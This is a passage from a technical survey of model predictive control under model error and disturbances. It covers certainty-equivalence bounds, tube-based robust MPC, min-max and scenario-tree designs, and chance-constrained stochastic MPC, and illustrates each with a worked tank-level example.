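An error in a model parameter shifts the input by an amount proportional to the error. Because the cost curve is flat at its minimum, this shift raises the cost by an amount proportional to the square of the error. Mania and colleagues prove this for linear plants with quadratic costs, additive Gaussian noise and no constraints, whether the controller measures the whole state or has to estimate it.

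The tank with an uncertain pump, x+ = x + (1 + θ)u + w, shows how far the rule extends. The controller assumes θ = 0 and uses a gain of 0.618. Ignoring the input limit, the table compares its average cost with that of the best gain for the true pump.

| Error θ | Excess cost |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15% |
| 0.2 | 0.61% |
| 0.4 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 364% |

Up to θ = 0.4, doubling the error roughly quadruples the excess cost. The cost then grows much faster and becomes infinite at θ = 2.236, where the loop loses stability.

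With the tank's numbers, the theorem's general bound covers a far smaller range, applying only to parameter errors below about 0.09%. Mania and colleagues compare their result with an earlier robust design by Dean and colleagues, which explicitly accounts for possible model error. That design's condition holds for errors of up to 7.6% on the same tank, but its guaranteed excess cost shrinks only in proportion to the error. Simulations by Dean and colleagues showed the same trade-off. The nominal controller did better when the error was small, but it needed a more accurate model to stabilise the plant reliably.

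*Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* extends the analysis to nonlinear plants with input limits. In this paper, Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024) compare MPC based on a wrong parameter with an ideal controller that knows the true parameter and has an infinite horizon. They assume no additive noise and no state constraints. The target must be an equilibrium for every possible parameter value, and the input limits must be inactive there. The ratio of the two costs is then at most

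(1 + b)/(1 − e − a)

The term e is the loss from a finite horizon, and it shrinks as the horizon N grows. The terms a and b come from the model error and go to zero as that error does. The bound requires e + a < 1, which also guarantees stability.

A longer horizon lowers e but can raise a and b, because the wrong model's errors accumulate over more steps. If one step of the plant can stretch the distance between two states by a factor above 1, the bounds on a and b grow exponentially with N. A longer horizon can therefore worsen the guarantee when the model is wrong. By contrast, Shin and colleagues study linear plants with a controller that knows the exact noise distribution, and the loss from cutting its horizon short shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows.

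For small errors, a and b are proportional to the error, even for linear plants with quadratic costs. This is consistent with the quadratic rule of Mania and colleagues, whose controller is exactly optimal when the model is right. A controller with a short horizon is slightly off the optimum even when the model is right, so the cost curve already has a slope there.

Kuntz and Rawlings's version of the tank controller, with a gain of 0.6, illustrates the difference. When the model is correct, this controller has a cost 0.06% higher than the best controller's. The excess rises to 0.38% if the pump is 10% weaker than assumed and falls to 0.02% if the pump is 10% stronger, because the best gain for the stronger pump is closer to 0.6.

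Liu and colleagues simulated a plant with two states and 100 different true models for each size of error. The cost ratio grew linearly for small errors and roughly quadratically above an error of 0.005. For errors of the same size, the direction of the error affected the cost more than the horizon did, an effect that a worst-case bound cannot capture. They call their bounds conservative and recommend them for judging trends, not for predicting the actual cost.

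### When noise moves the best operating point

Many plants have no natural target state. Economic MPC instead uses a quantity such as energy use or negative profit as the stage cost, and the optimiser finds the best way to operate the plant. Without noise, the best long-run regime is often a steady state. Under persistent noise, the plant cannot stay at any single state, so the best regime can no longer be a steady state.

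*Stability and performance of stochastic economic MPC* (Schießl, Selder and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a stationary process, in which the state and input keep varying at random but their joint probability distribution stays the same. In the tank with the cost e^y − y, the best such process has an average level of −ln(cosh σ), and the level is σ above that average half the time and σ below it the other half. The nominal controller produces the same fluctuation around 0. At σ = 1, the best average level is −0.43, and the nominal controller's cost is 7.6% higher than that of the best process.

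Schießl and colleagues study a controller that minimises the expected cost over N steps using the true noise distribution, without a terminal cost or terminal set. Their main assumption is a form of dissipativity: a suitably corrected stage cost penalises every step away from the best stationary process. The plant must also be able to approach that process at a bounded extra cost, and the optimal costs must vary continuously near it. Under these assumptions, the controller's long-run average cost lies between L and L + ν(N), where L is the average cost of the best stationary process and ν(N) shrinks to zero as N grows.

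They illustrate the result with the plant x+ = (u − x)² + w and the cost x² + 25u², where w is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.25 with probability 0.3. From any state, the two possible next states lie 0.75 apart. In 20,000 simulated runs with horizons of 3, 4 and 5 steps, a longer horizon brought the distribution of the state closer to the stationary distribution and the average cost closer to L. They had proved dissipativity only for a similar cost, but the computed solutions behaved as the theory predicts.

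The theorem shows what a controller that knows the noise distribution can achieve. It does not bound how much performance a deterministic controller loses, and the paper does not test one.

That loss can be large when noise changes which of two operating points is better. Suppose a tank's cost is 50y² near level 0 and 0.1 + ½(y − 5)² near level 5, and pumping is free. The nominal controller chooses level 0, where the noise-free cost is lowest. With disturbances of ±s, the average cost is 50s² at level 0 and 0.1 + ½s² at level 5, so level 5 is better once s exceeds 0.045. At s = 0.1, the nominal controller's average cost is 0.5 per step, compared with 0.105 at level 5. The fourth-order theorem does not cover this case, because the best input jumps at s = 0.045 instead of shifting smoothly with the noise.

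## Robust controllers for disturbances with a known bound

Nominal MPC tolerates small disturbances, but the general proofs do not specify how small they must be or guarantee that the plant respects its state limits. A designer who knows a set W that contains every possible disturbance can obtain both a specific tolerance and a guarantee on the state limits. The usual method is constraint tightening, in which the optimiser uses stricter limits than the real ones to leave a margin for any disturbance in W.

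### Why a fixed plan runs out of room

Suppose a tank's level follows x+ = x + u + w, with disturbances |w| ≤ 0.1, and must stay within 1 of the target. A cautious controller could search for a fixed list of inputs that respects this limit under every disturbance sequence. After k steps, the actual level can differ from the predicted one by up to 0.1k, so the predicted level must stay within 1 − 0.1k of the target. At ten steps, the predicted level must equal the target. With a horizon of eleven steps, the optimisation has no solution, even if the tank starts at its target.

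Yet this tank is easy to control, because the pump could cancel a disturbance ten times as large at every step. The optimiser finds no plan because its predictions leave out the corrections that later measurements will allow. *Multi-stage robust nonlinear model predictive control* (Lucia, 2025) calls this traditional approach open-loop robust MPC. It takes little computation but can be very conservative, as *Robust & Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Cheng, 2012) notes. *Robust Dynamic Optimization* (Messerer, 2025) illustrates the problem with a car taking a corner. If the plan ignores future steering corrections, the car has to stay much farther from the corner than if the plan includes them.

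For the tank, a simple correction is enough. The table shows the largest possible prediction error when the inputs are fixed and when the pump also removes 61.8% of any deviation from the plan at each step.

| Steps ahead | Error, fixed inputs | Room left | Error, with correction | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.138 | 0.862 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.840 |
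| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.162 | 0.838 |

### A tube around the plan

In 2005 Mayne, Seron and Raković turned this idea into a controller for linear plants. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, describe the construction and refine it. They split the state x into a planned state z, which follows the nominal model, and an error e = x − z. The input likewise has a planned part v and a correction:

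z+ = z + v

u = v − 0.618(x − z)

Subtracting the planned state from the actual one gives

e+ = 0.382e + w

Neither z nor v appears in this equation, so the designer can bound the error before knowing the plan. If |e| is at most 0.162, the next |e| is at most 0.382 × 0.162 + 0.1 = 0.162. The interval |e| ≤ 0.162 is therefore robustly invariant. Placing this interval around each planned state gives a tube that contains every trajectory the disturbances can produce.

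The planned level must therefore stay within a tightened limit of 1 − 0.162 = 0.838. The correction never exceeds 0.618 × 0.162 = 0.1, so the planned input must stay within 0.9. The controller then works as follows.

1. Measure the present state x.
2. Choose a starting point z(0) within 0.162 of x, and N planned inputs, to minimise the nominal cost. The planned states and inputs must respect the tightened limits, and z(N) must lie in a terminal set.
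3. Apply u = v(0) − 0.618(x − z(0)).
4. At the next time step, return to 1.

The terminal set must satisfy the usual nominal conditions, but with the tightened limits. For the tank, it can be the whole interval |z| ≤ 0.838, because the law v = −0.618z keeps the planned level in that interval with an input of magnitude at most 0.52. Every level within the real limit of 1 is then an admissible starting state.

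With linear constraints and a quadratic cost, step 2 is a quadratic program, as in nominal MPC for a linear plant. The only extra decision variable is z(0), so Raković and Mayne describe the increase in complexity as marginal. The designer computes the tube in advance.

That computation is harder for a plant with several states. The smallest tube is the infinite sum of the sets W, MW, M²W and so on, where M is the matrix that multiplies the error at each step. Designers can rarely compute this sum exactly. A standard approximation adds the first few sets and enlarges the result slightly to cover the rest. For the tank, the first three terms add up to 0.1528, and the sum of the next three is 0.056 times as large. Dividing 0.1528 by 1 − 0.056 gives 0.162, which is the exact answer for a single state.

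### Why the guarantees return

Suppose the optimisation has a solution at x, with a plan that starts at z(0). The controller applies its input, and the plant moves to x+ while the plan moves to z(1). The error between them is still at most 0.162, so z(1) is an admissible starting point for the next plan. The shifted plan from z(1) respects the tightened limits and ends in the terminal set, as in the nominal proof, so the optimisation has a solution at x+ whatever the disturbance was. The nominal proof needed the plant to land exactly on z(1), whereas the tube controller only needs the new plan to start there, which is possible because the optimiser chooses the plan's starting point.

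Constraint satisfaction takes one line for each limit:

|x| ≤ |z| + |e| ≤ 0.838 + 0.162 = 1

|u| ≤ |v| + 0.618|e| ≤ 0.9 + 0.1 = 1

The comparison of costs also goes through, with V now the optimal cost of the plan:

V(x+) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(z(0), v(0))

The planning model has no disturbance term, so the planned state converges to the target and the plant ends within 0.162 of it. In general, if the set of feasible starting states is bounded, the state's distance from the tube's cross-section around the target shrinks exponentially. Raković and Mayne credit this theorem to their paper with Seron. Once the plant is inside that cross-section, the planned inputs are zero and only the correction acts.

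The tube makes no difference to the tank away from the limits. The planned input is −0.618z and the correction is −0.618(x − z), which add up to the same −0.618x as before. The tube matters when the best operating point lies on a limit. If the operator wants the tank as full as possible, nominal MPC can overflow in half of all steps. The tube controller aims for 0.838 and never overflows as long as |w| ≤ 0.1, but the average level is 0.162 lower.

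### The width of the tube

The size of the margin depends on how strongly the pump corrects errors. If the pump removes a fraction K of the error at each step, with K between 0 and 1, the tube's half-width is 0.1/K, and the correction needs an input of up to K × 0.1/K = 0.1. A stronger correction therefore narrows the tube without using more of the pump's range. With K = 1, the pump cancels each error one step later, and the full tank can run at 0.9 instead of the 0.838 allowed by the LQR gain, which minimizes the average cost but not the margin.

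On larger plants, a stronger correction usually needs more of the input range. Raković and Mayne therefore use a linear program to find a correction that removes the effect of each disturbance after a fixed number of steps. The program minimises a weighted sum of the shares of the state and input limits that the tube takes up. In their example, the plant has two states, each disturbed by up to 0.5, and the tube takes up half of each state limit and 37% of the input limit.

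An earlier design, by Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa in 2001, starts each plan at the measured state. The initial error is zero, so the limits can tighten step by step, as in the last column of the table above. They are looser at the start of the plan, but the optimiser can no longer choose a starting point closer to the target.

A strong correction can also shrink the region from which a controller can start. Chisci, Falugi and Zappa (2002), in *Receding-Horizon Control of Constrained Uncertain Linear Systems with Disturbances*, study this trade-off between a large initial region and a small final one. If the tank has no state limit, the law u = −Kx respects the pump's limit for |x| ≤ 1/K and ends within 0.1/K of the target:

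| Gain K | Largest starting level for this law | Final distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 0.162 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The form of the bound matters as well as its size. Messerer compares a limit on each disturbance with a limit on the whole sequence, such as √(w(0)² + w(1)² + …) ≤ 0.1. Without feedback, ten disturbances can move the tank by 1 under the first limit but by only 0.32 under the second, because they cannot all reach 0.1. For linear plants, a limit on the whole sequence also gives tubes made of ellipsoids that a computer can propagate exactly. With a separate limit at each step, the exact sets are not ellipsoids, so the designer has to use larger ellipsoids that contain them.

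### Stability with a nominal cost

The tube controller uses W only to tighten the limits, and its objective ignores disturbances. McAllister and Rawlings prove that this is enough for stability, for both linear and nonlinear plants. They analyse an idealised controller that optimises the parameters of a feedback policy, such as the numbers v in u = Kx + v. The policy must satisfy all state, input and terminal constraints under every disturbance sequence in W, but the optimiser minimises only the cost of the undisturbed trajectory. Practical tube designs tighten the limits by at least as much as this idealised controller.

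The theorem assumes that W is known exactly, the model and costs are continuous, and the feasible set is bounded. The terminal law must keep the state in the terminal set under every disturbance in W, but the terminal cost is required to fall only for w = 0. Then the optimisation always has a solution, and the closed loop is input-to-state stable. If the disturbances are also independent and identically distributed with mean zero, the closed loop is stable in expectation. The expected stage cost has a similar bound.

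The proof uses the shifted policy, which is admissible for every disturbance in W because the old policy had to be. The cost comparison and the averaging over w are then the same as for nominal MPC. Unlike in the nominal theorem, the designer specifies W and can keep hard state constraints, but must find a terminal set that is invariant under every disturbance in W. If W is small enough and the nominal design's terminal law is continuous, that design's terminal set satisfies this requirement.

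McAllister and Rawlings also simulated a linear plant with two states in which the first state had to stay within 1 of the target. At each step a disturbance of 0.05 pushed this state up or down, each with probability 35%. To reduce the cost of the second state, both controllers first moved the first state towards its limit. Nominal MPC, which treated the limit as soft, moved the state exactly to the limit, so the next disturbance pushed it outside in about a third of cases. The tightened controller left a margin, which kept the state inside. From the second step onwards the two performed almost equally well. The tightened controller also nearly matched one that minimised the expected cost, even though it did not use the probabilities.

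### Optimising for the worst case

Min-max MPC also accounts for the disturbance in the objective, by minimising the highest cost that any disturbance sequence in W can cause. Raimondo, Limon and colleagues survey three versions in *Min-max model predictive control of nonlinear systems*. The first optimises a fixed list of inputs, which leads to the extreme caution described above. The second optimises over all feedback policies, which gives the best worst-case result but is practically intractable. The third is a compromise that optimises over policies with a fixed form, such as a linear correction plus a free input at each step, so the optimiser only has to choose a few numbers.

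A tank controller with a horizon of one move shows how the objective changes behaviour. Using the stage cost ½(x² + u²) and the terminal cost 0.809x², it minimises

½(x² + u²) + max over |w| ≤ 0.1 of 0.809(x + u + w)²

The maximum equals 0.809(|x + u| + 0.1)², which has a corner at u = −x. For |x| ≤ 0.162 the best input is −x, whereas nominal MPC applies −0.618x. Under persistent zero-mean disturbances, the average cost per step is 24% higher than with the nominal controller, but the highest single-step cost once the tank has settled falls from 0.018 to 0.010.

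Planning for the worst case can weaken the stability guarantee. Raimondo and colleagues show that standard min-max MPC guarantees only practical stability, meaning that the state ends within a certain distance of the target, but the bound on that distance does not shrink to zero when the actual disturbances do. This is because the guaranteed fall in cost contains a constant, based on the worst disturbance in W, that remains even when w = 0. The tank does better than this guarantee, since it returns to the target once the disturbances stop.

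The survey gives two remedies that restore input-to-state stability under fairly mild assumptions. One subtracts a multiple of |w|² from the cost, so that the maximisation no longer automatically selects the largest disturbances. The other switches to a fixed control law near the target. Controllers that combine tightened constraints with a nominal cost do not have this problem.

### Scenario trees

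If a disturbance can take only a few values, the controller can plan for each one separately. Scenario-tree MPC, also called multi-stage MPC, starts from the present state and branches at every step, with one branch for each possible disturbance. Each node has its own input, so the plan includes a response to each possible sequence of earlier disturbances. The current disturbance is still unknown when the controller acts, so all branches that leave a node share that node's input.

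Messerer notes that this method solves the constrained problem exactly, even for nonlinear plants, if the list of disturbance values is complete. It is also exact for some continuous ranges of disturbances. The worst case always lies at a corner of W if the next state is a linear function of the state and input (plus a constant), the function's coefficients depend linearly on the disturbance, and the costs and constraints are convex. For the tank, the tree then needs only the branches w = −0.1 and w = 0.1. For other nonlinear plants, a plan that works at the corners may fail for a disturbance in between.

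The drawback of this method is the size of the tree. Over ten steps, the controller must choose 1,023 inputs for the tank instead of 10. Lucia's example is an industrial polymerisation reactor with eight states, three inputs and two uncertain parameters. If each parameter could be high or low at every step, ten steps would produce more than a million final states. Designers often let the tree branch only for the first step or two and hold the parameters constant afterwards. This makes the problem manageable, but the plan no longer covers every sequence.

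### Tubes for nonlinear plants

For a nonlinear plant, the error depends on the plan, so the designer cannot bound it separately without further assumptions. Suppose the tank also has a small nonlinear inflow:

x+ = x + 0.1x² + u + w

With the same correction as before, the error follows

e+ = 0.382e + 0.1(x + z)e + w

The middle term is the mismatch with the linear error equation. If x and z both stay within 1 of the target, this term is at most 0.2|e|, so |e+| ≤ 0.582|e| + 0.1. The tube's half-width grows from 0.162 to 0.239, and the planned level must stay within 0.761 of the target instead of 0.838.

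*Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) states these requirements in general form, as a bound on the mismatch and a tube cross-section large enough to absorb both the mismatch and the disturbance. For a linear plant, the mismatch is zero and the smallest linear tube is large enough. A strongly nonlinear plant may have no such cross-section that fits inside the constraints.

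A fixed-size cross-section must cover the worst mismatch anywhere in the operating range. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) instead optimises the plan together with the planned response to disturbances. It proves recursive feasibility, constraint satisfaction and input-to-state stability. The proof requires a terminal set that is robustly invariant under the disturbances and under the model errors within that set.

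A common shortcut is to linearise the model around the planned trajectory and ignore the remaining error. Messerer calls the result "approximate robustness", since the limits hold for the linearised plant but not necessarily for the real one. In principle, one can bound the linearisation error and restore the guarantee.

Computing time is another obstacle. For a plant with n states, an ellipsoidal tube adds an n × n matrix to each predicted state, and the work per iteration of a standard solver grows with the sixth power of n. Messerer describes a faster method that alternates between solving the nominal problem with fixed margins and updating the margins along the new trajectory. Its work grows only with the third power of n, as in nominal MPC. The resulting plan satisfies the tightened limits but is not quite optimal, because the optimiser does not account for how changing the trajectory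 would change the margins.

Optimising the corrections along with the plan makes the tube narrower but requires more computation. Even for a linear plant, the optimisation problem is not convex if the corrections respond to the measured state. It becomes convex if they respond to past disturbances instead, but the number of gain matrices then grows with the square of the horizon, reaching 190 for a horizon of 20 steps. Mayne judges some proposals for robust and stochastic MPC too complex and computationally demanding for the process industries, the largest users of MPC.

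### Fewer admissible starting states

Robust controllers can also reject starting states that nominal MPC handles safely. McAllister and Rawlings demonstrate this with a tank that has a stronger pump and no limit on its level:

x+ = x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 2 and |w| ≤ 1

Both controllers use the terminal set |x| ≤ 2. Nominal MPC plans to move the state by 2 at every step, so it accepts starting states up to 2 + 2N. The robust controller must guarantee that the state reaches the terminal set within N steps even under the worst disturbances, which can undo half of every move. It therefore accepts starting states only up to 2 + N.

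The larger set is also safe for nominal MPC under the same disturbances. At its edge, the controller applies a full move of 2 towards the target, so the plant ends 1 further inside the set even if the disturbance pushes it back by 1. With N = 5, nominal MPC can therefore start anywhere up to 12, but the robust controller only up to 7. From x = 10, nominal MPC reaches the terminal set after at most nine steps, while the robust controller finds no plan because its horizon is only five steps. A horizon of eight steps would remove the problem but would require more computation.

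This example refutes the idea that a robust design always works from more starting states, but it does not establish the opposite. McAllister and Rawlings point out that the comparison is difficult for general nonlinear plants, where nominal MPC may tolerate a given W only in a small region. The example also has no state limits, which are the main reason to tighten constraints. McAllister and Rawlings recommend tightening when nominal MPC's own margin is too small, or when safety requires a guarantee that the state stays within its limits.

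### Disturbances beyond the bound

The proof no longer holds when a disturbance falls outside W, but the consequences depend on the plant's state at the time. Suppose the original tank, designed for |w| ≤ 0.1, is within 0.162 of its target when a disturbance of 0.5 arrives. The new level is at most 0.562 from the target, which is still an admissible starting state. The optimiser chooses a new starting point for its plan, and the tank recovers.

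The same controller has much less margin when it runs the tank as full as possible. A disturbance of 0.2 then raises the level from 0.838 to 1.038, and the tank overflows. The next plan would have to start within 0.162 of this level, at 0.876 or above. The tightened limit is 0.838, so the optimisation has no solution, even though the pump could remove the excess in a single step. A controller with hard constraints therefore needs a fallback for disturbances outside W.

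Soft state limits provide one, as they do for nominal MPC. Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under large disturbances*, instead let the plan start further from the measured state than usual, at a penalty. In the overflowing tank, the plan could start at 0.838 while the correction brings the real level back down. The state may still exceed its limit for a time, but the optimisation has a solution and the closed loop keeps a stability guarantee.

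Designers can also calculate in advance how large W can be. For the tank with a correction gain of 0.618, the tightened limits leave no admissible plan once the disturbance bound exceeds 0.618. With a gain of 1, the design works for bounds up to 1. Beyond that, no controller can guarantee the level limit, because a single disturbance could break it. *Anytime Primal–Dual Certification of the Maximum Disturbance Radius in Robust MPC* (2026) addresses the general problem of finding the largest disturbance that a robust controller can tolerate, and lists nonlinear plants and disturbance sets that adapt over time as topics for further work. Such a certificate gives the size of disturbance that the design can withstand, but designers still need physical knowledge or data to determine whether real disturbances stay below it.

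## Stochastic controllers with constraints on probability

A tube protects the tank against every sequence of disturbances up to 0.1, including sequences that will almost certainly never occur. If w is uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, the probability that five disturbances in a row exceed 0.09 is about one in three million. The tube still allows for an endless run of 0.1s, so a tank that should be as full as possible has to run 0.162 below its limit.

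A designer who knows the distribution of the disturbance, and who can accept an occasional small violation, can use a chance constraint instead:

P(x(k+l) ≤ 1 given x(k)) ≥ 1 − ε

Controllers that use the distribution in their constraints, their cost or both are called stochastic MPC. A probability constraint requires that, given the present state, the level l steps ahead respect the limit with probability at least 1 − ε. In *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues (2015) name stock levels in a warehouse and temperatures in a chemical reactor as suitable applications.

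### From a probability to a margin

As with a tube, the designer splits the state into a planned part z and an error e, which follows e+ = 0.382e + w. Each plan starts at the measured state, so e starts at zero. The optimiser knows z exactly, and only e is random. The level therefore stays below 1 with 95% probability exactly when

z(l) ≤ 1 − q(l)

where q(l) is the 95% quantile of e(l), the value that the error exceeds 5% of the time. The chance constraint has become an ordinary limit on the planned state. For linear plants, Lorenzen and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent, so the conversion adds no caution of its own. The designer can again compute every margin in advance, and the controller still solves a quadratic program.

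If the noise is Gaussian, q(l) is 1.645 standard deviations of the error. In the tank example, the disturbance is uniform with a standard deviation of 0.058, and the standard deviation of the error settles at 0.0625. Treating the error as Gaussian gives a margin of 0.103. The exact margin is 0.100, compared with 0.162 for the tube.

| Steps ahead | Worst case | Worst case, except for the last disturbance | 95% quantile |
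|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.138 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.100 |
| Many | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.100 |

The quantile column barely grows after the second step, because independent disturbances tend to cancel. (The third column belongs to an older design, described below.)

The reduction in margin depends on knowing the distribution. If the designer knows only the mean and variance, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality requires a margin of 4.36 standard deviations, or 0.27 for the tank, which is wider than the worst-case margin. When the distribution has no convenient formula, Lorenzen and colleagues simulate many disturbance sequences, sort the resulting errors and read off the quantile. The constraint then holds only with a chosen level of confidence, since the samples may be unrepresentative.

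Most plants have several limits. A joint chance constraint requires all of them to hold at once with the stated probability, and a tightened version of it may need more linear constraints than the original, or infinitely many. Designers usually split the allowed probability of violation between the limits instead, for example 2.5% for an upper limit and 2.5% for a lower one. Lorenzen and colleagues warn against another shortcut, which is to find the smallest region that contains the error with 95% probability and guard against every error in it. In their example with a skewed disturbance, this gave the whole 5% to the upper limit and left the lower limit with its full worst-case margin.

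### One step or the whole run

A controller that allows a 5% chance of violation at each step can still be almost certain to violate the constraint over a longer period. If the operator wants the tank as full as possible, the controller aims for 0.91 at every step, and the tank overflows whenever w exceeds 0.09. Overflows at different steps are independent, so the probability of at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

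On other plants, violations may come in clusters. The average is still at most five per 100 steps, but more runs have no violations at all. In the extreme case, 5% of runs violate the limit at every step and the rest never do. A per-step constraint does not distinguish between these cases, although their practical consequences may differ greatly.

The simplest way to protect a whole run is to divide the allowed probability of violation by the number of steps, because the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step. A 95% guarantee over 100 steps then requires 99.95% at each step. For the tank, this raises the long-run margin from 0.100 to about 0.143 and removes most of the advantage over the tube. The Gaussian approximation, which worked well at 95%, now gives a margin of 0.206, which is more than the disturbances can ever produce. If the noise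 were truly Gaussian, the tank would need that margin, and no finite margin would protect it forever.

### An unlucky disturbance

Chance constraints also undermine recursive feasibility. The nominal proof reuses the old plan at the next step. Suppose that plan put the level two steps ahead at 0.901, the highest value the table allows. One step later, that moment is only one step ahead, so the limit on the planned level is 0.910. But the disturbance w has changed the predicted level by 0.382w, so the old plan breaks the new limit whenever w is above 0.024, which happens 38% of the time.

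The tank's pump can move the level by 1 per step, so the optimiser simply finds another plan. A plant with less room to manoeuvre may have none. Consider

x+ = 2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1.12

and the same uniform disturbance. The state should be as high as possible, but may exceed 1 in at most 20% of steps. The 80% quantile of w is 0.06, so a controller that looks one step ahead aims for 0.94. It can do this again at the next step only if the state is at most 1.03, because 2 × 1.03 − 1.12 = 0.94. Whenever w exceeds 0.09, the state lands above 1.03 and the optimisation has no solution. This happens with a probability of 5% at each step, so the controller fails after 20 steps on average.

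With unbounded noise, even a very cautious plan can fail in this way. Li, Li and He (2021), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems with Unbounded Additive Uncertainties*, say that recursive feasibility typically cannot be guaranteed in that case. They use a weaker property, probabilistic resolvability, which means that if the problem has a solution now, it has one later with a stated probability. On its own, a probability of 95% per step would guarantee only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 steps without a failure, so their design also lets the plan start further from the measured state than usual, with a penalty for doing so.

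### Securing the next step

If disturbances are bounded, a controller can rule out infeasibility. Earlier designs did so by assuming the worst case for every disturbance except the last in each prediction (third column of the table). The shifted plan then remains admissible, but the margin is nearly as wide as the tube's.

Lorenzen and colleagues keep the quantile margins and add one constraint on the first step. Before the controller starts, the designer computes the largest set of states from which some admissible input keeps the plant in the set under every possible disturbance. The optimiser must choose a first input that brings the plant into that set, again under every possible disturbance. Every state in the set has an admissible plan, so the optimisation problem at the next step always has a solution.

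In the example above, the set is |x| ≤ 1.02. From 1.02, the strongest input brings the planned state to 0.92, and the worst disturbance returns the actual state to 1.02. The controller therefore aims for 0.92 instead of 0.94 and exceeds the limit in 10% of steps instead of 20%. A controller that allowed no violations would have to aim for 0.90. The extra constraint reduces performance somewhat, but less than full robustness would.

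Predicted inputs may also exceed their limits with a small probability, which makes planning less cautious. The applied input always stays within its limits, because the current state is known and the first input needs no correction.

The guarantee is strong because the next state respects each limit with the required probability, whatever state the plant has reached. The proof requires a linear plant and independent disturbances with a known bound, and computing the invariant set can be laborious for plants with many states.

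Dropping the worst-case margins makes the stability proof harder, because it normally compares costs with the shifted plan, which may now be inadmissible. Lorenzen and colleagues let the designer cap the probability of this event at a value εf. If the shifted plan stays admissible for enough steps in a row, the plant reaches the terminal set. Such a run of steps always has a positive probability, so with probability one it eventually happens. From then on, the controller applies the LQR law and the plant stays in the terminal set. The tank's level ends within 0.162 of its target, as it does with a tube. A larger εf admits more starting states but may slow convergence.

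Lorenzen and colleagues tested the design on a linear model of a voltage converter, with one limit that the state was allowed to exceed up to 20% of the time. In 10,000 simulated runs, the state exceeded it in an average of 20% of the first six steps, the maximum allowed, compared with 14.4% under an earlier method based on a confidence region. With more limits added, the new controller's set of admissible starting states was 1.7 times the size of the older stochastic design's and 3.4 times the size of a robust controller's.

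### Judging risk from the start of the run

Unbounded noise requires a different approach, since no first move can guarantee that the next step is feasible. In 2020, Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed a scheme called indirect feedback. It applies the constraints to a planned trajectory that starts at the initial state and follows the nominal model regardless of the disturbances. New measurements enter the optimisation only through the cost function. Because the planned trajectory contains no noise, the shifted plan always satisfies the constraints, as in the nominal proof.

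The tradeoff is that the limit holds at each step with probability 95% only as seen from the start of the run, averaged over all the ways the run might go. For the tank, the planned level stays at 0.90 and the actual level is 0.90 + e. Over many runs, 5% of levels at any given time are above 1. But if inflows have already raised the level to 1.05, the probability of another overflow at the next step is 29%, and if the level is low, it is zero. McAllister and Rawlings (2022) point out in *Nonlinear Stochastic Model Predictive Control* that a constraint on the next step given the current state is more restrictive than one conditioned on the initial state. Only the former limits the probability of an overflow in the next minute given the level an operator reads on the gauge now.

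The original scheme relies on linear dynamics, which make the error independent of the plan. Köhler and Zeilinger (2024), in *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems*, remove this restriction. They replace the error distribution with a sequence of sets that contain the difference between the actual and planned states with the required probability, whichever inputs the optimiser chooses. The optimiser keeps the planned state far enough inside the limits that the sets around it also lie inside them. The noise may be unbounded and its distribution may change over time, but it must have zero mean and be independent from step to step. The designer must know the model and a bound on the noise covariance, and the controller must measure the full state.

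The resulting controller always has a solution and satisfies the per-step constraints, and its expected cost is bounded. In a version that plans to the end of a fixed task, the expected cost is no higher than that of carrying out the first plan without replanning. The computing time of the practical version is comparable to that of nominal MPC.

Under Gaussian noise, the correction −0.618e is unbounded, so many stochastic designs impose input limits only with a stated probability. Köhler and Zeilinger enforce the limits at every step by applying the same input to the plant and the nominal model. The difference between the two trajectories then shrinks only if the plant's own dynamics bring them together, a property they measure with a contraction metric. The tank does not have this property, so without a correction its error is a random walk, and the 95% margin reaches 0.95 after 100 steps.

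### Eroding the safe set

Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, start from the same framework but protect the whole run. Their method shrinks the safe set by a distance r(t), which they call set erosion, and requires the nominal trajectory to stay inside what is left. The distance must satisfy

P(|x(t) − z(t)| ≤ r(t) for all t ≤ T) ≥ 1 − δ

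If the nominal trajectory z stays at least r(t) away from every unsafe state, the plant stays safe for the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ. The optimisation contains no random quantities, so any deterministic MPC solver can handle it. For a vehicle among obstacles, eroding the safe set means enlarging each obstacle by r(t).

The method's value depends on how fast r(t) grows as δ shrinks. A bound based only on the variance grows like 1/√δ. For the tank's error, a 99.99% guarantee at a single step would require a margin of 100 standard deviations, or 6.2. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large values are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution, or rarer. Their bound then grows only like √log(1/δ). For the tank with its usual correction and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.058, it gives an erosion depth of 0.28 for 95% safety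 over 100 steps and 0.36 for 99.99%, so reducing the permitted risk by a factor of 500 increases the depth by only 0.08.

This result rests on several assumptions:

- The noise is additive, independent from step to step and sub-Gaussian, with mean zero and a known scale σ.
- The designer knows a Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which one step of the plant can stretch the distance between two states under the same input.
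- The run has a fixed length T.
- From every permitted starting state, some input sequence keeps the nominal trajectory inside the eroded sets for the whole run.
- The terminal set lies inside all the eroded sets, and the nominal model can remain in it.

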